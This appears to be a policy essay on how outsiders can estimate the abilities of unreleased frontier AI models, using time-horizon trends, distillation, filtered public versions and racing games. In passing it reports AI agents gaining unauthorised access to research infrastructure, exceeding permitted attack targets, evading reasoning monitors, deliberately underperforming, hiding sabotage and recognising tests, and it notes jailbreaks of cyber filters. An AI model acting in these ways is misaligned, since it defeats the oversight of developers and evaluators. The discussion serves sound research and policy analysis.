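A two-month lag is a larger gap in ability when models improve quickly. METR measures ability by a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the model completes about half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may itself finish such a task in minutes.

If the horizon doubles every D months, a model that is L months ahead has a horizon 2^(L/D) times as long. With a doubling time of four months, a 2.5-month lead makes the horizon about 1.5 times as long (2^0.625), and a nine-month lead makes it about 4.8 times as long (2^2.25).

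METR's estimate of the doubling time has changed a lot. It first found that horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, after adding harder tasks, METR (2026) estimated 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest figure, about 3.6 months. The table shows how many times longer a hidden model's horizon would be than a public model's at each pace.

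| Hidden model's lead | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 2.5 months | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 9 months | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 8.4 |

If Larkfield's public model can complete a ten-hour task half the time, then at the latest pace a hidden model 2.5 months ahead can do the same with a task of about 16 hours. A model nine months ahead, Kokotajlo's upper figure, can handle 57 hours, which is more than a working week. At the old pace of doubling every seven months, a nine-month lead would reach only 24 hours. A 2.5-month lead is therefore still a modest advantage, but a nine-month lead is much more serious than it used to be.

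The doubling time is the more reliable part of this calculation. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change in either direction would put the nine-month multiple between 4.8 and 6.9. The horizons themselves are less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. So outsiders can estimate the ratio of an unreleased model's horizon to a public model's more confidently than its length in hours.

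A fivefold difference in time horizon also doesn't always represent the same improvement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, for tasks that take humans roughly 2 to 30 minutes, human time is a poor guide to difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier models are now well past that easier range, so a given multiple probably reflects more progress than it did when models could only manage tasks of a few minutes.

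A hidden lead may matter less in real research work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while actual research involves vague goals and other people. A model nine months ahead might therefore be five or six times better by METR's measure but have a much smaller advantage in running a project.

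Another weakness of the calculation is that METR's trend tracks models by release date. The calculation is accurate for hidden models only if they improve at the same pace as public ones. If a company's best models are accelerating its own research, their lead over public models may be growing, and this will show up in the public trend only later.

METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The central estimate was 1.9 times the earlier pace, measured on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. At that rate, a 2.5-month lag would equal nearly five months of progress at the earlier pace. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the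 true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3, and its estimate was only 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

### What a proof or a test score reveals

Outsiders have to infer the current frontier from clues. A mathematical proof is among the most reliable, because anyone with enough training, or a proof-checking program, can confirm it without trusting the company. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that an internal Claude model had found a surprisingly fast way to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, with no human input. The result sets a minimum for what the company's most capable system could do at the time.

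Estimating a model's general ability from a proof is much harder. A company can announce the problems its model solved without disclosing the ones it failed to solve, even if there are hundreds. People may also have helped. For example, the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the agents that used Google DeepMind's internal version of Gemini 4 to prove one case of a conjecture about numbers. A model that proves theorems may still be poor at work whose results are harder to check.

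A proof also reflects both the strength of the model and the computing power behind it. Live Science reported in September that OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, took about 10,000 agents 88 hours. That is roughly a century of work for a single agent. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's guess that companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does. A customer with the same model and an ordinary budget might therefore never see it do anything comparable, and might wrongly conclude that the company had a much better model in reserve.

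Outsiders can use a company's computing capacity to estimate the largest training run it could attempt. Capacity is hard to hide, since large data centres need land, chips and a great deal of electricity. But outsiders can't see how the company divides its chips between training, research and customers, or whether a run succeeded. A company might double its capacity just to serve more subscribers.

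Independent test scores make models easier to compare, but they arrive late. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR publishes an estimate only once a model is public, and testing usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR also warns against treating its results as a complete record of the most capable models. It added an early version of Mythos Preview on May 8, 2026, about a month after Anthropic's announcement, and warned in the same update that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. So even a company that submitted its best model to METR might learn little more than that the model was very strong.

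A company's own scores can fill some of this gap. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone were consistent with a single jump when Mythos arrived and the same pace of progress before and after it. He thought this explanation no longer worked once he included the internal models on METR's chart. dprkay looked at the same data points and preferred a jump at Mythos followed by a pace about 1.6 times the earlier one. The two agree that progress sped up, but a few extra data points from Anthropic considerably changed how outsiders read the trend, and Anthropic decided which ones to release.

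### How well extrapolation has worked

Extending the trend in past public models' scores is the only method that requires no cooperation from a developer. Its predictions in 2026 have been poor, with most of the errors in the same direction.

On January 14, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. At the time, the longest that METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early March METR had estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The estimate was very uncertain, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra already considered her forecast much too conservative.

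Companies spend weeks preparing a model for release, so Anthropic had very probably trained most or all of Opus 4.6 by the time Cotra made her prediction. Some Anthropic employees could therefore have corrected an expert forecast on the day she published it. Forecasts based on public models start from where the frontier was a couple of months ago, and their error grows if the pace of progress has changed since.

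Forecasters who follow the field closely made a similar mistake about AI's effect on research. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz thinks they should have been less surprised, because people with inside information had been saying for some time that progress was speeding up.

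### Leaks, incidents and official statements

Leaks are valuable because developers usually don't choose them. Outsiders learned from the Mythos leak that a much stronger model existed, but the description came from a draft of Anthropic's own publicity, so it was hardly neutral. Gizmodo pointed out that the news suited a company reportedly planning to sell shares to the public, though it saw little reason to think Anthropic had left the files exposed on purpose. Outsiders learn even less from a leaked name such as Q*, after which people knew that OpenAI had something but could argue for months about what it was.

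Incidents show what a model does outside a carefully designed test, including things its makers never asked it to do. When the victim is another company, as in the break-in at Hugging Face, the developer can't easily keep the incident quiet. When the damage stays in-house, outsiders depend on the developer to disclose it. On July 19, agents in a hacking evaluation got unauthorised access to OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and outsiders can read about it because OpenAI published a report. They can't know how many similar incidents companies have kept to themselves. A capable model that behaves well will also cause no incidents, so a few months without any is weak evidence about how capable the strongest models are.

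Staff can describe what they have seen, but many are careful. Shlegeris says the safety researchers he knows usually tell him only what their employers would approve of, although others occasionally let important secrets slip. Companies also boast about work in progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that OpenAI has promoted an internal model in training since August 28. Such statements are better evidence that something new exists than of how good it is.

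Securities filings deserve more weight, because a company that misleads investors can face legal penalties. In its early November filing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). To meet the threshold, capabilities must be advancing, or be about to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI must be a plausible cause. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the project, concluded that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold already, which would make the filing rather cautious.

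### What the best-informed outsiders could publish

METR's stay at Anthropic gave outsiders their closest look yet at unreleased frontier models, and far better evidence than leaks or extrapolation could provide. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held around fifteen interviews and examined data on internal models' scores, training and use. It took no payment from Anthropic.

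METR said in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are missing, which they wouldn't know from an ordinary company report.

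The visit also made it possible to compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall speedup had exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

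Anthropic's public statement was defensible, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. But the wording put the company on the reassuring side of a line that mattered to its own safety rules. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Few outsiders could have reached that second judgement from the public report, which is a good reason to prefer an evaluator's reading of the private data to a developer's summary of it.

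An evaluator with full access to one company, such as Anthropic, would still have to guess what models OpenAI, Google and Safe Superintelligence were running. Shlegeris points out that, apart from gossip, employees learn about a competitor's models when everyone else does, and that some companies also keep secrets from their own staff. V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was much better than most people had expected, including employees of American AI companies.

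## What tests on a weaker version reveal about the withheld model

METR spent weeks inside Anthropic, but most scientists will never see inside a frontier developer and have to work with the models on sale. How much a public model reveals about a withheld one depends on how the developer made the public one, which may be a smaller model distilled from the withheld one, the same model behind filters, or its predecessor. Stix and colleagues are therefore too sweeping when they think outsiders can't confidently extrapolate from public evidence to the risks of a model used only inside a company.

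### A smaller model trained on the stronger one's answers

A distilled model's scores set a rough minimum for the model it was distilled from. If the public model can plan a chemistry experiment, the withheld model almost certainly can too. It is much harder to tell how far the withheld model exceeds that minimum.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published both a large reasoning model, R1, and several small models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help, which allows a direct comparison (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). One small model, with roughly a hundredth as many weights as R1, reached 95% of R1's score on a set of 500 mathematics problems (92.8% against 97.3%). It reached 70% of R1's score on a harder mathematics exam (55.5% against 79.8%) and only 57% on a programming test (37.6% against 65.9%). The gap was smallest on the easiest test, partly because R1 had almost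 no room left to score higher.

If R1 had been withheld, outsiders would have had the small model's scores but not those ratios. Suppose a distilled public model scores 45% on a new test of dangerous ability. If it kept 95% of its parent's score, the parent scores about 47%, but if it kept 57%, the parent scores about 79%. A regulator who considers anything above 50% dangerous can't tell from the public score whether the parent exceeds that threshold.

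Distillation can also pass on preferences and faults. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on those numbers. Asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls about 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Students also picked up harmful tendencies from a misaligned teacher, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

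The effect disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers meant nothing. Cloud and colleagues' mathematical explanation is that if the two models start from the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs makes the student more like the teacher in general, whatever the outputs are about.

An odd fault in a public derivative may therefore come from the withheld parent, even if the developer screened the training data carefully. But a smaller model normally has a different base from its parent, so ordinary distillation probably doesn't pass on hidden faults in this way. The smaller model would still copy faults that show in the parent's answers. Finding no faults in a small public model is thus weak evidence that the parent has no hidden ones. Charnock and colleagues cite this research in asking developers to disclose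 how their internal and public models are related.

A developer can also deliberately remove most of an ability by suppressing it before distilling. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Bruce Lee, Addie Foote and colleagues (2025) started with models they had trained to stop showing certain knowledge. A little more training brought the knowledge back, so the models had still contained it. But when they trained a fresh network on such a model's outputs, the new network copied the behaviour without most of the suppressed knowledge. An outsider who can retrain a public model might therefore recover an ability that the developer had only suppressed, but would find little to recover if the developer had then distilled that model into a new network.

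### Mythos behind Fable's filters

Outsiders know much more about how Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are related. They are the same model with and without extra filters, as are the later 5.2 pair. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the version 5 models, a report on their abilities and risks, says the filters screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, or the development of frontier AI. For cybersecurity, a detector checks the model's internal activity on every request and sends anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block it. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and the user sees a notice.

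A test of Fable 5 is in effect a test of Mythos 5 when the filters don't trigger, and Anthropic reports broadly comparable scores for the two. When the filters do trigger, the test mostly measures Opus 4.8. This happened so consistently on hacking tests that Fable 5's scores would have been nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8, so Anthropic didn't publish them. The table therefore compares Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 with its safeguards off.

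| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Turn crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| Complete the stages of an attack on part of the Chrome browser | 78% | 40% |
| Crash open-source software without hints about its flaws | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| Reproduce a known software flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| Answer virology questions that include images | 56% | 47% |
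| Speed up the training of a small language model | 69.6 times | 32.6 times |

Fable scores around 78% on reproducing known flaws, less than six points below Mythos. On the Firefox test, the difference is about 80 points. A scientist who could test only Fable couldn't tell from its scores which tests have the largest gaps between the two models.

The virology scores are fairly close, and both are far above the experts' average of 22%. Anthropic was more worried by an exercise that a Fable user couldn't repeat. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours with Mythos to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists did better than all three teams with plant disease specialists. With only six teams, this could be luck, but it suggests that Mythos can make up for scarce expertise.

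Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not reach its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. Someone with access only to Fable can't check the conclusion, because biology questions can switch them to Opus. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described the range of questions that trigger the switch as sometimes comically broad.

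Tests on Fable reveal more about Mythos's ability in AI research, because the filter for that field is meant to block only certain work, such as building pretraining systems and designing AI chips. Anthropic expects it to leave most AI research unaffected. But even without a filter, a low score can understate a model's ability. On the training-speed task, Opus 4.8 did worse than the older Opus 4.7, which achieved a 50.7-fold speedup. Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of follow-up improvements, though its best attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 had the ability but used it less consistently.

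Alignment findings should carry over well between models with the same weights. Anthropic relied on this when it inferred from tests on Mythos 5 that Fable 5 would be similarly aligned. Outsiders can do the reverse and use Fable to study how often Mythos is likely to invent facts or falsely report that it has finished a job. They have to check that Fable produced the answers, though, because many alignment tests give a model the chance to hack something or sabotage AI research, and those topics may set off the filters.

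A single test run can also contain work by both models. On the Chrome test, Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after 27 turns on average. If Opus takes over at that point, the transcript provides little evidence of what Mythos would have done next. Anthropic describes Fable's overall behaviour as a mixture of the two.

Notices help researchers tell deliberately weakened answers from the model's ordinary ones. Anthropic at first hid its restriction on AI development. If it had kept the restriction hidden, researchers could have measured weakened answers without knowing it.

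Filters also change from one version to the next. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models, Fable 5.1 can look for vulnerabilities in source code. If the public version suddenly improves at such a task, the developer may have loosened the filter without improving the underlying model.

### A public pass and a private failure

Suppose a regulator considers a model dangerous if it produces a working cyberattack in at least half of its attempts. Larkfield's sealed model succeeds 88% of the time. Larkfield sells a filtered version, which sends 99% of cyberattack requests to an older model that succeeds 9% of the time. The sealed model answers the 1% that the filter misses.

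The regulator's testers make 500 attempts on the public version. The older model handles 495 of them and succeeds about 45 times, while the sealed model handles the other five and succeeds about four times. The public version therefore scores 49 out of 500, or just under 10%, and passes easily, even though the sealed model would have failed by 38 percentage points.

Running 50,000 attempts wouldn't correct the mistake, because the testers would only measure the same 10% more precisely. The 10% figure is right for judging what customers can do with the product, but not for judging what Larkfield's staff can do with the sealed model or what a thief could do with its weights.

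If Larkfield labels each answer with the model that produced it, the testers can see that four of the five unfiltered attempts succeeded. A model with a 9% success rate would do at least that well only about once in 3,300 sets of five, so a much stronger model is very probably behind the filter. Five attempts are too few to estimate its success rate well, especially since requests that get past a filter may be unusually easy or innocent-looking. Without labels, the testers can't tell these four successes from the other 45.

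Testers can also try to defeat the filter. Britain's AI Security Institute attacked the cyber safeguards on Fable 5 and within hours found a way to get answers to single hacking questions. After about two more days, its team could sometimes get Fable to complete several steps of an attack, though not reliably a long one. Each success shows something the underlying model can do. Failures are harder to interpret because either the filter or the model's own limits could have caused them.

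### Extrapolating from smaller and older models

When the withheld model is a new generation, outsiders have neither its weights nor a model trained on its answers, but they can test a series of older or smaller models and extend the trend. This works well under good conditions. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Akshita Bhagia, Jiacheng Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a "ladder" of small models with about 1% of the computing power that two larger models needed. They used the ladder to estimate how a model's size and amount of training data affect its error on a task, measured by the probability it assigns to the right answer, and then how that error translates into accuracy.

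The researchers predicted the larger models' accuracy to within two percentage points on four multiple-choice tests, but missed by about seven points on average on four others. These are good predictions, but the researchers knew the size of both larger models and how much data had gone into them, and they controlled how the small models were trained. Outsiders usually know none of this about a withheld model, and much of its ability may come from training after the stage that the ladder of small models covers.

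Comparing model generations requires less inside knowledge but is riskier, because a new model can depart from the trend. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored clearly above the trend line for earlier frontier models on Anthropic's combined index of test scores. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released to the public after announcing Mythos Preview, were back on that line. Anyone extending the trend from public models that spring would have seen each new release fit it, even though a model they couldn't use was already above it.

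Scores can jump even when the underlying skill grows smoothly. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the attack 11% of the time (0.8^10). If its reliability on each step rises to 97%, it completes the attack 74% of the time (0.97^10). Something like this may explain the Firefox results. Opus 4.8 often got control of part of the processor's memory but rarely turned that into a full attack. Mythos Preview's success rate was eight times as high. On the Chrome test, which gives credit for each stage, Mythos Preview scored less than twice as high as Opus. Outsiders who want to predict how a stronger model will perform should therefore measure partial progress as well as finished attacks.

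No such adjustment can anticipate every change in behaviour. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. OpenAI says in Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* that Astra also writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and that this was unintended. If the developer didn't intend the change, an outsider studying Sol had little chance of predicting it.

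Behaviour can also improve abruptly. OpenAI gave Sol and Astra difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI had designed this test in light of the Hugging Face break-in, and it had also changed Astra's training to improve its alignment. Outsiders who extrapolate from older models can't know what a developer will decide to fix next. A more capable model also isn't always more dangerous in every respect. Mythos 5 is more capable overall than Mythos Preview, but it scored lower on two tests of whether a model can misbehave without a monitor noticing.

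### Results that nobody outside can repeat

In June 2026 Anthropic found a fault in its own training-speed test. The test ran on rented virtual machines with different processors, so a model's score depended partly on which machine it got. Anthropic ran the test again using the same type of processor throughout. The speedup achieved by Mythos Preview rose from 42.4 to 60.8, while that of Opus 4.6, the best public Claude model when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, barely changed, from 30.1 to 30.8. The correction increased Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 from 41% to 97%.

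Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction. An independent laboratory could have run a similar test on Opus 4.6 and noticed that something was wrong, but it could have tested Mythos Preview only if Anthropic gave it access. A company might also look less carefully for an error that makes a dangerous model seem weak, since fixing it would bring unwelcome attention.

Publishing more details of a test doesn't fully solve this. Some of Anthropic's biology tests used a helpful-only version of Mythos 5. Outsiders who repeated those tests on Fable would encounter refusals and filters. If their results differed, they couldn't tell whether the cause was a mistake by Anthropic or the difference between the two systems.

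Alignment research has a further problem, because a correct finding about one model may not hold for the next. A university team might build a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning to catch sabotage, and find that it works well on GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI found that Astra, when told to evade the monitors, could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught and could sometimes hide sabotage. The team's result would still be correct for Sol, but it would be a poor reason to trust the monitor on Astra.

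In that case the team could at least try again when OpenAI released Astra in September. If a developer delays a model by two months, outside research is two months out of date. If the developer never releases it, outsiders may keep improving methods for a kind of model that the developer no longer uses for its most important work, without learning where those methods fail. Models' awareness of tests makes this problem worse. During training, Mythos 5 reasoned more than earlier models about how its work would be graded, and it said more often that it was probably being tested. A method that gives accurate results on a public model may therefore make its successor look better than it is.

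### What researchers can still do with derivatives

Much good research doesn't need the strongest model. Cloud and colleagues discovered hidden trait transfer mainly with GPT-4.1 nano, one of OpenAI's smallest and cheapest models at the time, and showed a version of it in a tiny network that recognises handwritten digits. Their mathematical argument doesn't depend on a model's size. Weaker models are often better for such research because a university can afford to train hundreds of copies and change one thing at a time. Researchers who can download a model's weights can also examine its internal workings, which few developers would allow with their best model.

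Developers also run tests on substitute models. To test Fable's cyber safeguards, Anthropic and the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition on Opus 4.8 with similar filters. After about 100,000 attempts, no method had worked on every task, and only two had worked on particular tasks. Anthropic cautioned that the two models' detectors weren't identical and that participants couldn't automate their attacks. The British institute's quick success against Fable's own safeguards, though under different conditions, is a reason to take these cautions seriously.

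Derivatives are well suited to discovering how models work and inventing ways to test them. They are also well suited to measuring Fable outside the filtered subjects, where outsiders are studying the same weights that Mythos uses. They are least suited to settling the claims that matter most in a dispute over a sealed model, such as whether it is below a danger threshold or whether a particular monitor can control it. Somebody has to test the sealed model itself to settle those claims. Outside scientists could write the test, try it on a derivative and send it to the developer, which would run it on the sealed model and return the answers without giving anyone direct access. This would make much better use of the scientists' work, but they would still need someone they trust to confirm which model produced the answers.

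## What formal models say about racing when abilities are hidden

Like outside researchers, a rival developer has to guess how strong a withheld model is, and its guess affects how much time it thinks it can spend on safety. People who oppose announcing these models fear that an announcement will make rivals cut corners on safety. Economists and political scientists have studied such races with mathematical games, in which each player chooses the best response to what it expects the others to do. In these games, disclosure sometimes makes a race safer and sometimes more dangerous, depending mainly on how close the rivals are.

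### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the game-theoretic model behind Bostrom's worry that openness about capabilities could make a race worse. Each team has a capability, x, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

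A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In the simplest version, there are two teams, and each is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

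The solution depends on what the teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. In a blind race, no team knows any team's capability, even its own. In a secret race, each team knows only its own. In an open race, each team knows both teams' capabilities.

Teams in a blind race have the same information, so they choose the same s and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, d, its chance of winning rises by about d. Winning is worth s and losing to an equally careful rival is worth (1 − e)s, so the extra wins raise the team's expected payoff by about d × es. But the team is also more likely to cause a disaster in the half of races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by d × 1/2. The two effects balance when s = 1/(2e). Safety can't exceed 1, so teams with an enmity of 1/2 or less take every precaution.

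In a secret race, a team can set its safety level, s, according to its own capability, x. Suppose every team sets s at the same fraction, k, of x. The more capable team then always wins, so a team with capability x wins with probability x. If it lowers its safety by d, it also beats any rival whose capability is up to d/(1 − k) higher, and each of those wins is worth e × kx. The expected loss from the lower safety is d × x. The gain and loss balance when ek = 1 − k, which gives s = x/(1 + e). Weak teams take the fewest precautions because they seldom win, so the risk of an unsafe victory lowers their expected payoff only slightly. Stronger teams then reduce their own precautions to stay ahead of them.

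The leader in an open race has only one known rival. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can overtake it only by setting its own safety just below s minus the lead. The laggard values winning that way at about s minus the lead and staying behind at (1 − e)s, so it has no reason to overtake if the lead is at least es. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, which is lead/e, or 1 if the lead is larger than e.

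The stronger of two random teams has an average capability of 2/3 and an average lead of 1/3. At an enmity of e = 1, this team's safety is half its capability in a secret race and equal to its lead in an open one. Safety therefore averages 1/3 in both races, and the average risk of disaster is 2/3. The table also gives the average risk at lower levels of enmity.

| Enmity | Blind race | Secret race | Open race |
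|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |

### Large leads and small ones

A developer that has built and tested a model knows at least roughly how capable it is. When deciding whether to disclose this, it should therefore compare the secret race with the open one. In this version of the game, the open race is safer on average at every level of enmity below the maximum, e = 1, where the two are equally dangerous.

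Individual races differ widely around the averages. Suppose Larkfield has a capability of 0.9 and enmity is 0.5. If capabilities are secret, Larkfield doesn't know its rival's capability, so it sets its safety at 0.6 however capable the rival is.

| Rival's capability | Larkfield's lead | Risk if secret | Risk if open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 40% | 80% |

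Disclosure removes the danger when the rival is far behind, because the rival gives up and Larkfield can take its time. When the rival is close, disclosure doubles the danger, because Larkfield learns that taking many precautions could lose it the race. At this level of enmity, disclosure helps if the rival has less than two-thirds of Larkfield's capability. At e = 1, the threshold is half.

Judging by their public models, the leading AI developers seem fairly close in capability, so the last row may be the most realistic, which supports the defenders of silence. But Larkfield can't know which row it is in unless it knows its rival's capability as well as its own. A government that received confidential reports from both companies could work out which row applies and judge whether telling the companies would calm or intensify the race.

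These results seem to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' summary of their own work, in which danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. The blind race is indeed never more dangerous than the other two, but they explain later in the paper that an open race can be either safer or more dangerous than a secret one.

They also defend the blind race as realistic, because a team may know its resources without knowing how hard AI is to build or which approach will work. This still holds in part, since a company can know its model's test scores without knowing how close it is to a decisive breakthrough. But taken literally, the result is an argument against companies testing their own models, which they need to do to find out what precautions to take.

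Secrecy compares better with openness when capability matters more. In the version above, a team can make up for any difference in capability by dropping every precaution. If capabilities instead range from 0 to 2, dropping every precaution makes up for only half of the largest possible difference. At e = 1, the average risk is 33% in a secret race and 42% in an open one. At e = 0.5, it is 19% in a secret race and 23% in an open one.

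The order changes because a secret race is most dangerous when both teams are weak, while an open race is most dangerous when the teams are close in capability. As the range of capabilities widens, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close. At e = 0.5, secrecy becomes safer once the range reaches about 1.67. Nobody has measured the equivalent figure for AI companies, so we can't tell from the game whether secrecy is safer for them on average.

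### When luck also decides the winner

In this game, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. In real research, a slightly weaker team may get lucky and find the right idea first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to the game in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* and applied it to two states developing a dangerous military technology.

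The model represents the role of luck with a number, m, called decisiveness. A team's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)), where the lead is now the difference between the teams' scores after each has chosen its level of safety. A lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time at m = 1, 65% at m = 6, and 99% at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the game becomes the 2013 game.

Revealing capabilities makes states compete less if they are far apart, but it leads close rivals to cut their precautions to get ahead when small advantages are valuable. As luck matters more, cutting precautions raises the chance of winning by less, so close rivals in an open race quickly become more careful. States in a secret race respond more slowly, because the eventual winner is typically well ahead and a slightly larger role for luck hardly changes its chances.

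Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that disclosure makes a race safer unless decisiveness is high. In their main illustration, enmity is 0.9, capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, and open and secret races are equally risky when decisiveness (m) is 6. The open race is safer below that threshold, and the secret race is safer above it. The threshold is not very high, because a team with a lead of 0.1 still loses about a third of the time. But the advantage of secrecy doesn't keep growing as decisiveness rises. With the same enmity and range of capabilities, the 2013 formulas, which leave no room for luck, give an average risk of about 49% for both kinds of race.

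The researchers expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and high near the end, or when a project improves on an existing design. By that reasoning, disclosure would be most useful while nobody knows which approach to AI will work and most dangerous when success depends mainly on carrying out a known plan faster.

This argument is almost the reverse of the case for keeping quiet about surprising results from unfamiliar methods. Both can be right, because the game has a fixed set of competitors and so leaves out new entrants. News of a surprising breakthrough might make existing rivals more careful and also lead others to join the race.

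Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This seems closer to AI, where a company in second place may also be training and using a dangerous model. In all three kinds of race, risk rises as the loser's precautions matter more, partly because each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution.

### Laggards who gamble

In the games above, a large and visible lead is reassuring because the laggard gives up, but a laggard might gamble instead. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time. Each state starts at one of three levels of knowledge and has a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. It can wait or deploy the technology immediately. Deploying the most powerful version it can build gives it the best chance of winning but also the highest risk of disaster.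 The technology is safe at the top level, so a state has a reason to wait.

A simplified version of the laggard's choice shows when it would deploy early. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 30% chance of winning, an 11% chance of causing a disaster and a 59% chance of failing harmlessly and losing anyway. Let the harm to the laggard be 1 from a disaster and e from losing. The expected harm is e if it waits and 0.11 + 0.59e if it deploys, so it deploys if e is above about 0.27. If its chance of winning were only 5%, with the same risk of disaster, it would deploy only if e were above about 0.69.

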